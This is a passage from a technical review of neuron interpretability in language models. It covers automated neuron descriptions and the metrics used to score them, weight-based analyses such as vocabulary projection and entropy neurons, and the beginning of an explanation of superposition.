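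Bills and colleagues ran another experiment that helps to separate these causes. They started with random directions in one layer, then repeatedly had the explainer describe each direction and used gradients to adjust it to follow the simulator's predictions more closely. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 could therefore write and apply good descriptions when it had suitable units to describe. However, the researchers optimised these directions for the score itself, so the result doesn't show that the model being studied uses them.

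### Errors in the highest-scoring descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 descriptions drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that, by their count, scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and placed them in sentences, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the description. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 per cent valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

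The study treats a description as a prediction of when the neuron will be active. A description's precision is the share of phrases fitting it that activate the neuron, and its recall is the share of activating phrases that fit it. Gurnee and colleagues treated the neuron as the detector, which swaps the two terms. Average precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and the F1 score was 0.56. On average, the neurons were inactive on about a third of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and half of the phrases that activated them didn't fit. One "days of the week" neuron was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". A neuron for "color-related words" was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

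Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so an activation of 0.01 counted as much as one of 5. This lowers recall, because a description of a neuron's strong responses loses credit for every weak response it leaves out. It also raises precision, because even a slight response to a fitting phrase counts as a success. The third of fitting phrases that drew no response is therefore a clearer sign of error in the descriptions than the responses they missed.

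They also tested how well groups of neurons could identify the concept in a description. They selected the neurons whose own descriptions were most similar to it, trained a linear probe on their activations, and compared the result with a probe trained on random neurons from the same layer. These are the F1 scores:

| Number of neurons | Selected by description | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|
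| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

A probe finds a concept far better using a single neuron whose description matches the concept than using a random neuron. With 16 neurons, choosing them by description hardly helps, apparently because almost any group of that size contains enough information for the probe to find the concept.

To test whether the model uses the neurons as described, Huang and colleagues copied activations from one prompt to another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They ran it on "The year after 2000 is", recorded a neuron's activation, and inserted that value while the model processed the first prompt. If later layers get the year from this neuron, the answer should change to 2001.

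They applied this test to groups of neurons with descriptions about numbers, verbs, expressions of time, or locations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each concept, they exchanged the activations of the neurons with the most confident descriptions, from the top 1 per cent of a layer up to the whole layer. On most tasks, this changed the answer about as often as exchanging the activations of random neurons. Only the neurons with descriptions about numbers did better than chance.

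A further comparison suggests that inaccurate descriptions explain much of this failure, although the descriptions also cover only the text that activates a neuron, and the test measured its effects. The researchers ranked neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test prompts. This ranking used no information about effects either, but it worked far better on every task. In the first layer, its top 20 per cent of neurons produced 80 per cent of the whole layer's effect. The ranking did have the advantage of using the test prompts themselves, whereas GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from other text. Exchanging a single neuron's activation never changed an answer, though redundancy could produce that result even if the neuron carried the right information.

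Many descriptions are also too vague to test strictly. More than 30 per cent contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include mozzarella. Another is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language. This would make it clear what an explanation predicts, but readers would need training to understand it, and it would work only for concepts that a program can define.

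### Metrics that overlook a wrong description

A useful metric has to penalise both descriptions that are too broad and descriptions that are too narrow. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". "The word 'stop'" is too broad a description of this unit, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* examines which metrics do so. It expresses the evaluations from 19 earlier studies in one framework, as comparisons between two lists: a unit's activation on each input, and whether the concept is present in that input. Its introductory example has six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron for pets is active on the first three. Three common metrics give these scores to four possible descriptions, with precision and recall defined as in Huang's study:

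| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets a perfect score on recall, and "dog" and "cat" get perfect scores on precision. Only intersection over union singles out "pet". Researchers often evaluate a description by showing people the inputs that activate a neuron most and asking whether the description fits them. The paper shows that this method measures only recall, so a description as broad as "English words" could pass.

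Two sanity checks extend the example to other metrics. The missing labels test randomly deletes half of the correct labels for a concept, to simulate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds labels where the concept is absent, to simulate one that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. Of 18 metrics, only five passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score, and the area under the precision-recall curve. According to the paper, passing is necessary for a metric to be reliable, but not sufficient.

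Pearson correlation passes when researchers calculate it on a representative set of inputs, but fails when they use top-and-random scoring, a shortcut behind many of the results from Bills and colleagues. They scored each description on ten excerpts, five containing the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem using a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". Suppose 10 of 10,000 excerpts contain "2000" and another 10 contain "2001". If each excerpt counts as either active or inactive, the correlation between description and neuron over all 10,000 is about 0.71. With top-and-random scoring, the mistake can lower the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001", which has about a 0.5 per cent chance of happening. Otherwise the description gets a perfect score of 1.

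A high top-and-random score shows that the description helps a simulator distinguish the text that activates the neuron most strongly from unrelated text, which a description unconnected with the neuron would fail to do. But the score provides little evidence about closely related text that leaves the neuron inactive, or about the moderate activations that make up most of its activity. Feldhus and Kopf add that the simulator is itself an opaque language model, so it is hard to know how much of the score comes from the description and how much from the simulator's own skill at spotting patterns.

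The difference of averages, which researchers also use to rank neurons, is weak at detecting descriptions that are too narrow. Suppose the neuron for "2000" has an activation of 1 on those 10 excerpts and 0 on the rest. The difference is 1 for a description that covers all 10 excerpts and still 0.9995 for one that covers only five, because the average activation on the remaining 9,995 excerpts is 5 / 9,995.

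One way around these difficulties is to test the explainer on artificial units whose correct descriptions are known. Atkinson and Feucht describe a study in which Singh, Hsu and others built such units from phrases like "contains sarcasm". The method used in the study recovered 88 per cent of the correct descriptions, and about 67 per cent when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the texts available to it. The texts came from the same dataset as the phrases, which probably made the task easier. Each artificial unit also had one short description, which may not be true of real neurons.

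### Trained explainers and simulators

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, aimed to produce better descriptions at a lower cost. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a million chatbot conversations and a large sample of web pages. Because the model's neurons are gated, they collected the most positive and most negative activations separately and wrote a description for each sign. In one neuron the two signs were related, with the most negative activations coming from text about the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and the most positive from text about the East Coast or the "eastern" Sierra.

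OpenAI's prompts had listed an activation next to every token. Choi and colleagues found that this made the excerpts hard for the explainer to use, so they marked only the highly activating tokens. They also varied the prompt and generated many candidate descriptions per neuron, because quality differed greatly from one attempt to the next. For one neuron in the last layer, five attempts produced these scores:

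| Candidate description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Tokens with capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

Someone who had generated only one description might have concluded that the neuron had no clear meaning. Average scores rose quickly with the first few candidate descriptions and then more slowly, following a power law. Asking the explainer model to reason step by step lowered the scores, perhaps because it made the candidates more alike.

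Scoring so many candidates required a faster simulator. A general-purpose model has to be large to predict activations well from instructions alone, and its prediction is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability it gives each one. Choi and colleagues instead trained a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to output activations directly. They then trained the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, on the best of 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons. For the final database, the trained explainer wrote 25 candidates for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring candidate in each set. The process cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

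Average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, whereas in GPT-2 XL they declined with depth. In layers 14 to 18 and the last two layers, the scores formed two clusters, with many neurons either fairly easy or fairly hard to describe.

To compare the descriptions with human ones, four people each described several neurons, and the one with consistently higher scores, who was also an author of the study, went on to describe 100. This expert could check a description's score and revise it, and wrote about three per neuron. The researchers then scored each side's best description on new excerpts:

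| Simulator | Trained explainer | Human expert | Explainer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 neurons |
| Untrained, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 neurons |

The trained simulator had learned from machine-written descriptions, so it might favour their style. With an untrained simulator, the explainer's lead was smaller but still statistically significant (p = 0.02). The table shows that machines can match an expert on this metric at a scale no expert could manage. But the explainer had 25 attempts and the expert about three, so the table does not show that a single machine-written description is better than a single human one.

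Changing the simulator also lowered the score of the same descriptions from 0.61 to 0.38, so simulation scores from different studies are not comparable. Much of the apparent improvement over OpenAI's average of 0.151 may come from differences in the simulator, the subject model or the texts.

Choi and colleagues scored each description on 20 top excerpts and 5 random ones, so their scores have the same blind spot as OpenAI's. They note that the neurons contributing most to a particular output often have activations below the range the descriptions cover. This limits how reliable the descriptions are for labelling a circuit. When they tried a tool based on the database, they also found neurons labelled "bible" that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. They concluded that applications such as steering need a metric that rewards precision.

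### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single description of a polysemantic neuron has to leave some concepts out or become so broad that it predicts little. *NeuronScope* therefore writes a separate description for each apparent meaning. GPT-4o first drafts broad descriptions from the top excerpts, then splits them into statements that each give one condition for activation. Another program turns the statements into vectors and groups similar ones. GPT-4o then revises the most central statement in each group for up to five rounds. In each round it writes eight new versions, and a trained simulator selects the best.

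The study covered four layers in each of three models and, in each layer, the 200 neurons that were active most often. The table gives the range across layers:

| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

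In *NeuronScope*, revising the descriptions raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. The baseline was the same system without the revision stage, although the paper presents the gain as an improvement over single-pass descriptions. The gain shows that revision helps, but the comparison doesn't test whether splitting helps, because both versions split each neuron into the same number of meanings. The only comparison with Transluce's method is a list of examples without scores.

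Some of the gain may also come from selection. The system can try up to 40 revisions of each description, and the best one may partly fit chance features of the texts used for scoring. When Choi and colleagues rescored their best-of-25 descriptions on new texts, scores changed by 0.04 on average, which is close to the smallest gain here.

The number of meanings is harder to interpret. The system groups statements written by GPT-4o, not the excerpts, so the count depends on how GPT-4o words its drafts. For one Llama neuron, Transluce's method produced a single description, about American towns such as Corvallis and Rolla that appear alongside universities. *NeuronScope* gave three: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and the name of any town. Each is a special case of the next, so they are little evidence of three unrelated concepts. Three of another neuron's six descriptions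 concerned comments in code or the "#" symbol that introduces them.

Other cases look more like real polysemanticity. The neuron with the "#" descriptions also had one for plus signs that mark added lines in a record of changes to a program. But all six of its descriptions concerned programming, which could reasonably be called one broad concept. The study selected the most frequently active neurons, which may have broader roles than most, so its averages are weak evidence of how many meanings a typical neuron has.

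### Describing a neuron by its effect on the output

All of these methods describe the text that activates a neuron. OpenAI points out that a neuron active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The activating text and the simulation score would be the same in both cases.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) adds evidence about how a unit affects the model's output. One of its methods finds the tokens that a unit promotes by comparing the unit's output direction with the model's vocabulary. Another changes the unit's activation on a few inputs and records which tokens become more likely. A language model then turns either list of tokens into a description. Both methods take much less computation than a search for activating text, because the first requires only one matrix multiplication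 and the second only a few runs of the model.

The study evaluates descriptions with two tests. The input test checks whether a description identifies what activates the unit. In the output test, another language model reads the description and picks which of three sets of texts reflects the unit's effect, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. A description can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, the full-stop neuron's description would pass the input test but give that model no reason to expect a capital letter.

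People then compared input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 sparse autoencoder features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 per cent of the features. Combining them gave a broader account for another 23 per cent and a more accurate one for 23 per cent more. In this sample, descriptions based on activating text alone were therefore incomplete or less accurate for nearly half the features, though the proportions could differ for neurons.

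## Evidence from a neuron's weights

A neuron's input weights determine what it responds to, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. Both stay fixed once training ends, so researchers can study them without choosing a corpus. But a weight vector is a list of thousands of numbers. To interpret it, researchers have to compare it with something whose meaning they already know, and most studies use the model's vocabulary.

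### The key-value account

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) describes an MLP block as a memory that stores pairs of vectors, each a key and a value. The block compares its input with every key and returns a sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matches. Each neuron is one pair, with its input weights as the key, its output weights as the value, and its activation as the measure of the match. Unlike a standard neural memory, an MLP block doesn't use a softmax to make the match scores add up to 1, so many neurons can be strongly active at once.

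According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the transformer's inventors had pointed out this possibility in 2017. Geva and colleagues investigated what the memories contain. They conjectured that each key captures one or more patterns in the preceding text and that its value represents the distribution of tokens that follow. To test this, they ran training examples through a trained model and compared the resulting vectors with the keys. The patterns they found were interpretable to people, and tended to be shallow in lower layers and more semantic in upper ones. The values favoured tokens likely to come immediately after those patterns.

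This evidence about the keys still depends on activating text, so it has the same weaknesses as other lists of top examples. Only the values can be interpreted from the weights alone. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) studied the values in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They treated the residual stream as a changing distribution over the vocabulary, and each neuron's contribution as a small update to it. Many of these updates promoted a group of words that people could recognise as a concept. The researchers used this finding to control GPT2's predictions and reduced the toxicity of its output by almost 50 per cent.

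### Projecting a neuron onto the vocabulary

At the end of its computation, a transformer multiplies the normalised residual stream by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can calculate one neuron's contribution to each score separately. If we ignore the normalisation, its contribution to a token's score is the neuron's activation times that token's entry in W_U w_out.

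Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and take again the invented neuron with output weights (0.5, 0, −1, 0):

| Word | Row of W_U | Entry of W_U w_out | Added to score at activation 0.5 | Added to score at activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (2, 1, −2, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Tuesday | (2, 0, −1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| green | (0, 1, 2, 0) | −2 | −1 | −6 |

A researcher would conclude from the highest and lowest entries that the neuron promotes days of the week. With a real vocabulary, the researcher might read the top and bottom 50 tokens. If this were a gated neuron and its activation were negative, it would promote "green" and suppress the two days.

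Raising a word's score does not always raise its probability. If the three words start with equal scores, each has a probability of a third. An activation of 0.5 gives "Monday" 59 per cent, "Tuesday" 36 per cent and "green" 5 per cent. An activation of 3 raises the score for "Tuesday" by 6, but its probability falls to 5 per cent because the score for "Monday" rises by more, giving "Monday" 95 per cent.

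### Neurons that promote or suppress words

Reading such lists for every neuron would take too long, so Gurnee and colleagues used statistics to find neurons with a clear effect on the vocabulary. One of these is kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values account for most of the variation:

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

Here z is a token's entry in W_U w_out, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the entries. Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a normal distribution zero. The kurtosis is about 495 if a neuron raises the logits of 100 of 50,000 tokens by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged, and −2 if it does the same to half of the vocabulary. Skewness, which uses the third power instead of the fourth, shows whether the extreme values are positive or negative.

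In GPT2-medium, this method revealed three kinds of neurons. Prediction neurons, with high kurtosis and positive skewness, raise the scores of a small set of related tokens. One raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons, with high kurtosis and negative skewness, lower the scores of a small set of related tokens, such as those that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons have high variance because they divide the whole vocabulary in two. One raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of all other tokens.

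Prediction neurons become more common after about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all five GPT2-medium models they studied, which differed only in their random seeds. They found largely the same pattern in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They therefore revised the claim that MLP blocks build predictions by promoting concepts, arguing that late blocks both promote and suppress concepts.

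Suppression neurons would be easy to misinterpret from the text that activates them alone. A neuron that suppresses years is active far more often when the next token is a year, so someone reading its top excerpts might conclude that it predicts years, the opposite of its direct effect. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it becomes active when a year is plausible but not certain. Several prediction and suppression neurons often affect the same set of tokens, and their combined output may be a better estimate than any one neuron's.

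### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Gurnee and colleagues described a neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium that changes the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over different tokens. They called it an entropy neuron. Its effect on the scores varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron in the model, yet its weights were among the largest. Training included weight decay, which penalizes large weights, so the neuron's weights would probably have shrunk if it had no use.

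The neuron acts through the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model calculates the scores. In a simplified example, the stream has three coordinates and the model divides it by its length. The score for word A is 10 times the first normalised coordinate and the score for word B is 10 times the second. The third coordinate affects neither score directly.

| Residual stream | Length | Score for A | Score for B | Probability of A |
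|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 8 | 6 | 88% |
| (4, 3, 12) | 13 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 68% |

A neuron that writes 12 to the third coordinate therefore makes the model less confident without changing which word it prefers. When Gurnee and colleagues set the real neuron's activation to increasingly high values, entropy rose sharply on average and the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They also found a neuron with nearly opposite output weights that lowered entropy. But they had imposed these activations, and in some cases raising the first neuron's activation lowered entropy. They therefore could not say how the model normally uses that neuron.

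Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism on ordinary text. They set each neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in prediction error, once letting the normalisation adjust and once holding its scale fixed. In GPT-2 Small, holding the scale fixed greatly reduced the change for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, which shows that much of the entropy neurons' influence depends on normalisation.

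They also explained why such large output weights have so little direct effect. GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 scores, but about a dozen directions have almost no effect on any score. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, although the effects varied between models.

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small seems to act as a hedge. It slightly increases the error when the model is right, but prevents very large errors when the model is confidently wrong. It is also more active when a passage repeats, which makes the model very confident. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first reading of a passage, entropy during the repetition fell by up to 70 per cent. The neuron's activation also dropped when they disabled the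 attention heads that detect repetition.

The same study found neurons that change confidence in another way, by moving the model's predicted probabilities towards or away from each token's frequency in the training data. One such neuron in Pythia 410M has output weights that suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. It moves the prediction closer to the training frequencies, although its weights suggest the opposite, because the model on average gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies. Interpreting the neuron correctly therefore requires knowing what the rest of the model predicts.

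### Neurons that write for other components

Entropy neurons act through normalisation, but a neuron can also write output that attention heads in later layers use. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that switch heads off. An attention head distributes a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, and many heads often direct all of it to the marker at the start of the text. The median head in GPT2-medium copies 19.4 times less from this marker than from an average token, so attending to it has little effect. If a neuron raises the marker's share of a head's attention to 95 per cent and so cuts a noun's share from 50 per cent to 5, the noun's contribution falls to a tenth of what it was.

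The weights show which neurons could direct a head's attention to the marker. A head compares a query, calculated from the current position, with a key for each token it might attend to (an attention key, not an MLP neuron's input weights). The researchers multiplied each neuron's output weights by the matrix that produces the query, then by the marker's key. A positive result means the neuron's output draws attention to the marker. For one head in layer 5, they then removed the contribution of the highest-scoring layer 4 neuron from the head's input. The head paid less attention to the marker and had a larger output, as expected from the weights.

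Vocabulary projection would probably not reveal the role of a neuron in layer 4 of a 24-layer model, because it measures only the direct path from the neuron to the output. That is the only path for a neuron in the last layer, apart from normalisation, but the layer 4 neuron also feeds into 20 later layers. Those layers can respond to it in ways unrelated to the words its output weights resemble. An early neuron may therefore have a clear function even if its projection gives no clear list of words.

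Even a clear list of tokens can be ambiguous for neurons in early layers. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. If an early neuron's output resembles the vector for "Paris", the neuron may be recording that the current token is "Paris" rather than predicting that "Paris" comes next.

### How a neuron's input and output weights relate

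Another approach compares a neuron's input weights with its output weights, without using the vocabulary. Gerstner and Schütze did this for gated neurons using cosine similarity. They counted two vectors as aligned if their similarity was above 0.5 or below −0.5. In a space with 3,000 dimensions, the similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so values this far from zero are very unlikely to arise by chance.

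For the gate weights, only the size of the similarity matters, because flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron unchanged. This gives six classes:

| Class | w_in and w_out | w_gate and w_out | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Same direction | Aligned | Adds more of the direction it detects |
| Depletion | Opposite directions | Aligned | Removes the direction it detects |
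| Conditional enrichment | Same direction | Not aligned | Strengthens one direction when the gate detects another |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite directions | Not aligned | Weakens one direction when the gate detects another |
| Proportional change | Not aligned | Aligned | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, depending on the w_in direction |
| Orthogonal output | Not aligned | Not aligned | Writes a direction unlike either one it detects |

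For example, a conditional enrichment neuron might strengthen an existing prediction of "review", but only when the model expects a verb.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 25 per cent of neurons belonged to the first five classes, and in layers 7 to 11 about 50 per cent did. More than 80 per cent of these were conditional enrichment neurons. This class dominated the early-middle layers in all 12 models studied, while the last layers tended more towards depletion. In GPT-2, whose neurons are not gated, the neurons with opposite input and output weights are mostly in early layers instead.

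Gerstner and Schütze suggest that neurons in the early-middle layers add related information to a concept, which is one of the first steps in recalling a fact. For example, a neuron might detect "Ireland" and write something closer to "Dublin". These neurons' output weights are rarely very close to their input weights, which fits this explanation, but Gerstner and Schütze had not yet tested it with ablations.

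Gerstner and Schütze also found that a neuron's gate and input weights can be unrelated and still detect the same concept. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron with one as its gate weights and the other as its input weights activates strongly and positively only when both are present, so it detects (1, 1) more precisely than either vector could alone. They call this double checking. Low similarity between a neuron's gate and input weights therefore does not prove that they represent different concepts.

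The case studies compared neurons' weights with the text that activated them. One OLMo-7B neuron promotes "well" when both sets of input weights indicate that "well" is already a likely prediction. Its strongest activation was on "Oh" just before "well". The weights of a depletion neuron for "again" suggest that it should suppress "again" when that word is likely, but in some contexts it promoted the word. In those contexts, the gate value was slightly below zero, so the Swish function returned a small negative number, which reversed the neuron's effect. For all six main case studies, the researchers chose neurons in the last layers that were easy to interpret, so the results provide little evidence about typical neurons.

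### Separating the word sets in one neuron

A single output vector can promote several unrelated sets of words, and its highest-scoring tokens may then look like noise or show only the strongest set. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method for separating these sets. The method relies on the observation that neurons known to represent one concept tend to have high kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B, the median neuron of this kind had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers.

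ROTATE starts with one of the neuron's weight vectors, w, and searches for a nearby vector v with higher kurtosis. It does so by minimising

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first part rewards a sharp effect on a few tokens, the second penalises moving away from the original weights, and λ sets the balance between them. The method then excludes the tokens that stood out most and searches again, 50 times in all. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels. They found nearly the same channels when they repeated the process from different random starting points.

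One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B activates positively on text about negative and positive quantities, including comparisons in computer code, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". One of its output channels promotes "negative" and "positive" when the activation is positive. Others promote "wasn't", "until" and "waiting" when it is negative, so the channels correspond to two different roles for the neuron.

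The researchers tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A language model described each channel, and then wrote 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A channel was "faithful" if the neuron was significantly more active on the fitting sentences. In a test of completeness, another model saw a text that activated the neuron and had to choose the description of the matching channel from among five. The comparison method used learned features from sparse autoencoders, and the table gives the better of its two versions:

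| Model and layer | Faithful: ROTATE | Faithful: learned features | Faithful: random | Complete: ROTATE | Complete: learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% |

Guessing would give 20 per cent on the completeness test. ROTATE did better than the alternatives in every layer, but more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. Finding the channels requires no text, but the model that described them was given activating examples as well as the top tokens, so the results do not come from weights alone.

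Avrahamy and colleagues then removed individual channels from the gate weights. The neuron's activation fell close to zero on texts matched to the removed channel and stayed almost unchanged on others. The design somewhat favours this result, because removing a channel v lowers the gate sum by (w · v)(v · x), and the researchers had matched each text to the channel with the largest v · x.

For the output weights, the researchers inserted the neuron's output vector into a prompt in place of a token's vector and recorded the words the model generated. Removing a channel from the vector reduced the share of words associated with it by 87 to 90 per cent, while removing a different channel raised that share by 14 to 24 per cent on average. This shows that the model can extract the channels from the vector separately. But the researchers had to enlarge the vector greatly to make it work as a token,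 so the test doesn't measure the neuron's effect on ordinary text.

It is also unclear how strongly the original neuron promotes the words in its channels. In a sample of Gemma neurons, 97.1 per cent of the channels' top tokens ranked outside the top 200 for the unseparated gate vector. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, about what random tokens would have. The researchers take this as evidence that ROTATE finds words that ordinary projection misses. It could also mean that many of these words have little to do with the original vector. However, the median could also be near the middle if some tokens ranked near the top and others near the bottom.

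The best evidence that the channels are useful comes from descriptions of whole neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channel descriptions for 150 Llama neurons and compared them with Transluce's descriptions. A language model judged which description better explained a given activating text. For texts ranked between 100 and 500 by activation, it chose ROTATE's description in 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons. ROTATE's advantage was largest in this range, which suggests that weights can reveal roles that the highest-activating texts don't show. But ROTATE finds only directions aligned with the vocabulary, so it would miss entropy neurons and neurons that track position.

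## Why one neuron can carry several concepts

Researchers find neurons with several apparent meanings whether they read activating texts, write descriptions or decompose weights. If a network has fewer neurons than concepts, some concepts have to share a neuron. The sharing may instead be an accident of training, which a different training method might prevent.

### Distributed representation

The idea that one unit can help represent many things is older than language models. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton, Paul Smolensky and others who used neural networks to model the mind worked with distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity across many units stands for an item and each unit belongs to many patterns. They did not claim that each unit would stand for one concept, and from their point of view, a neuron with a single clear meaning needs explaining as much as one with several.

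The term has come to cover two different arrangements. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, illustrate them with sixteen items, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours:

| Code | Units | What one unit stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One item, such as a red triangle |
| Distributed over properties | 8 | One shape or one colour |
| Distributed over binary digits | 4 | One digit of the item's number |

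With eight units, the "triangle" unit is active for four items that share an obvious property. With four units, each unit is active for eight items that may have nothing in common, so a reader would call it polysemantic. The four-unit code also fails when two items appear together. If a red triangle is 0001 and a blue square is 0010, the pair gives 0011, which is the code for another item. The eight-unit code would still show that red, blue, a triangle and a square were present, though not which colour went with which shape.

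### A small model of superposition

Superposition gives a network some of the efficiency of the four-unit code. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in toy networks trained on invented data. In a toy network, researchers choose the concepts and can see exactly where the network represents each one, whereas nobody has a list of the concepts in a real language model.

The input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one concept (they call these "features"). Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n numbers into m, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the originals:

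h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column w_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents concept i. To read the concept back, the network takes the dot product of h with the same direction, adds a bias and applies ReLU. Training minimises

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where the importance I_i sets how much an error on concept i counts.

Without the final ReLU, the network represents only the m most important concepts. Representing another would interfere with those, and in a linear network this interference always increases the error at least as much as representing the extra concept reduces it. With the ReLU, the number of concepts represented depends on sparsity, which is how often each concept is absent. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five concepts and two dimensions. When all five concepts were always present, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles.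 At 80 per cent sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show why this works. Let their directions be w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart, and let the biases be zero. The dot product of any two different directions is −0.5. If each active concept has strength 1, the network gives:

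| Active concepts | h | Before the ReLU | Read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single concept comes back perfectly because the ReLU removes the negative interference. Two concepts together come back at half strength. Shi, Li and colleagues point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that no method of reading could recover all three concepts together, because they cancel and leave the same h as an empty input.

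Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often concepts are active together. Suppose each of the three concepts is active with probability p, independently of the others. The total squared error is 0.5 when two are active and 3 when all three are, so its average is 1.5p²(1 + p). Giving two concepts a dimension each and always guessing the average, p, for the third has an average squared error of p(1 − p).

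| Probability that a concept is active | Error with three overlapping directions | Error with two dedicated dimensions |
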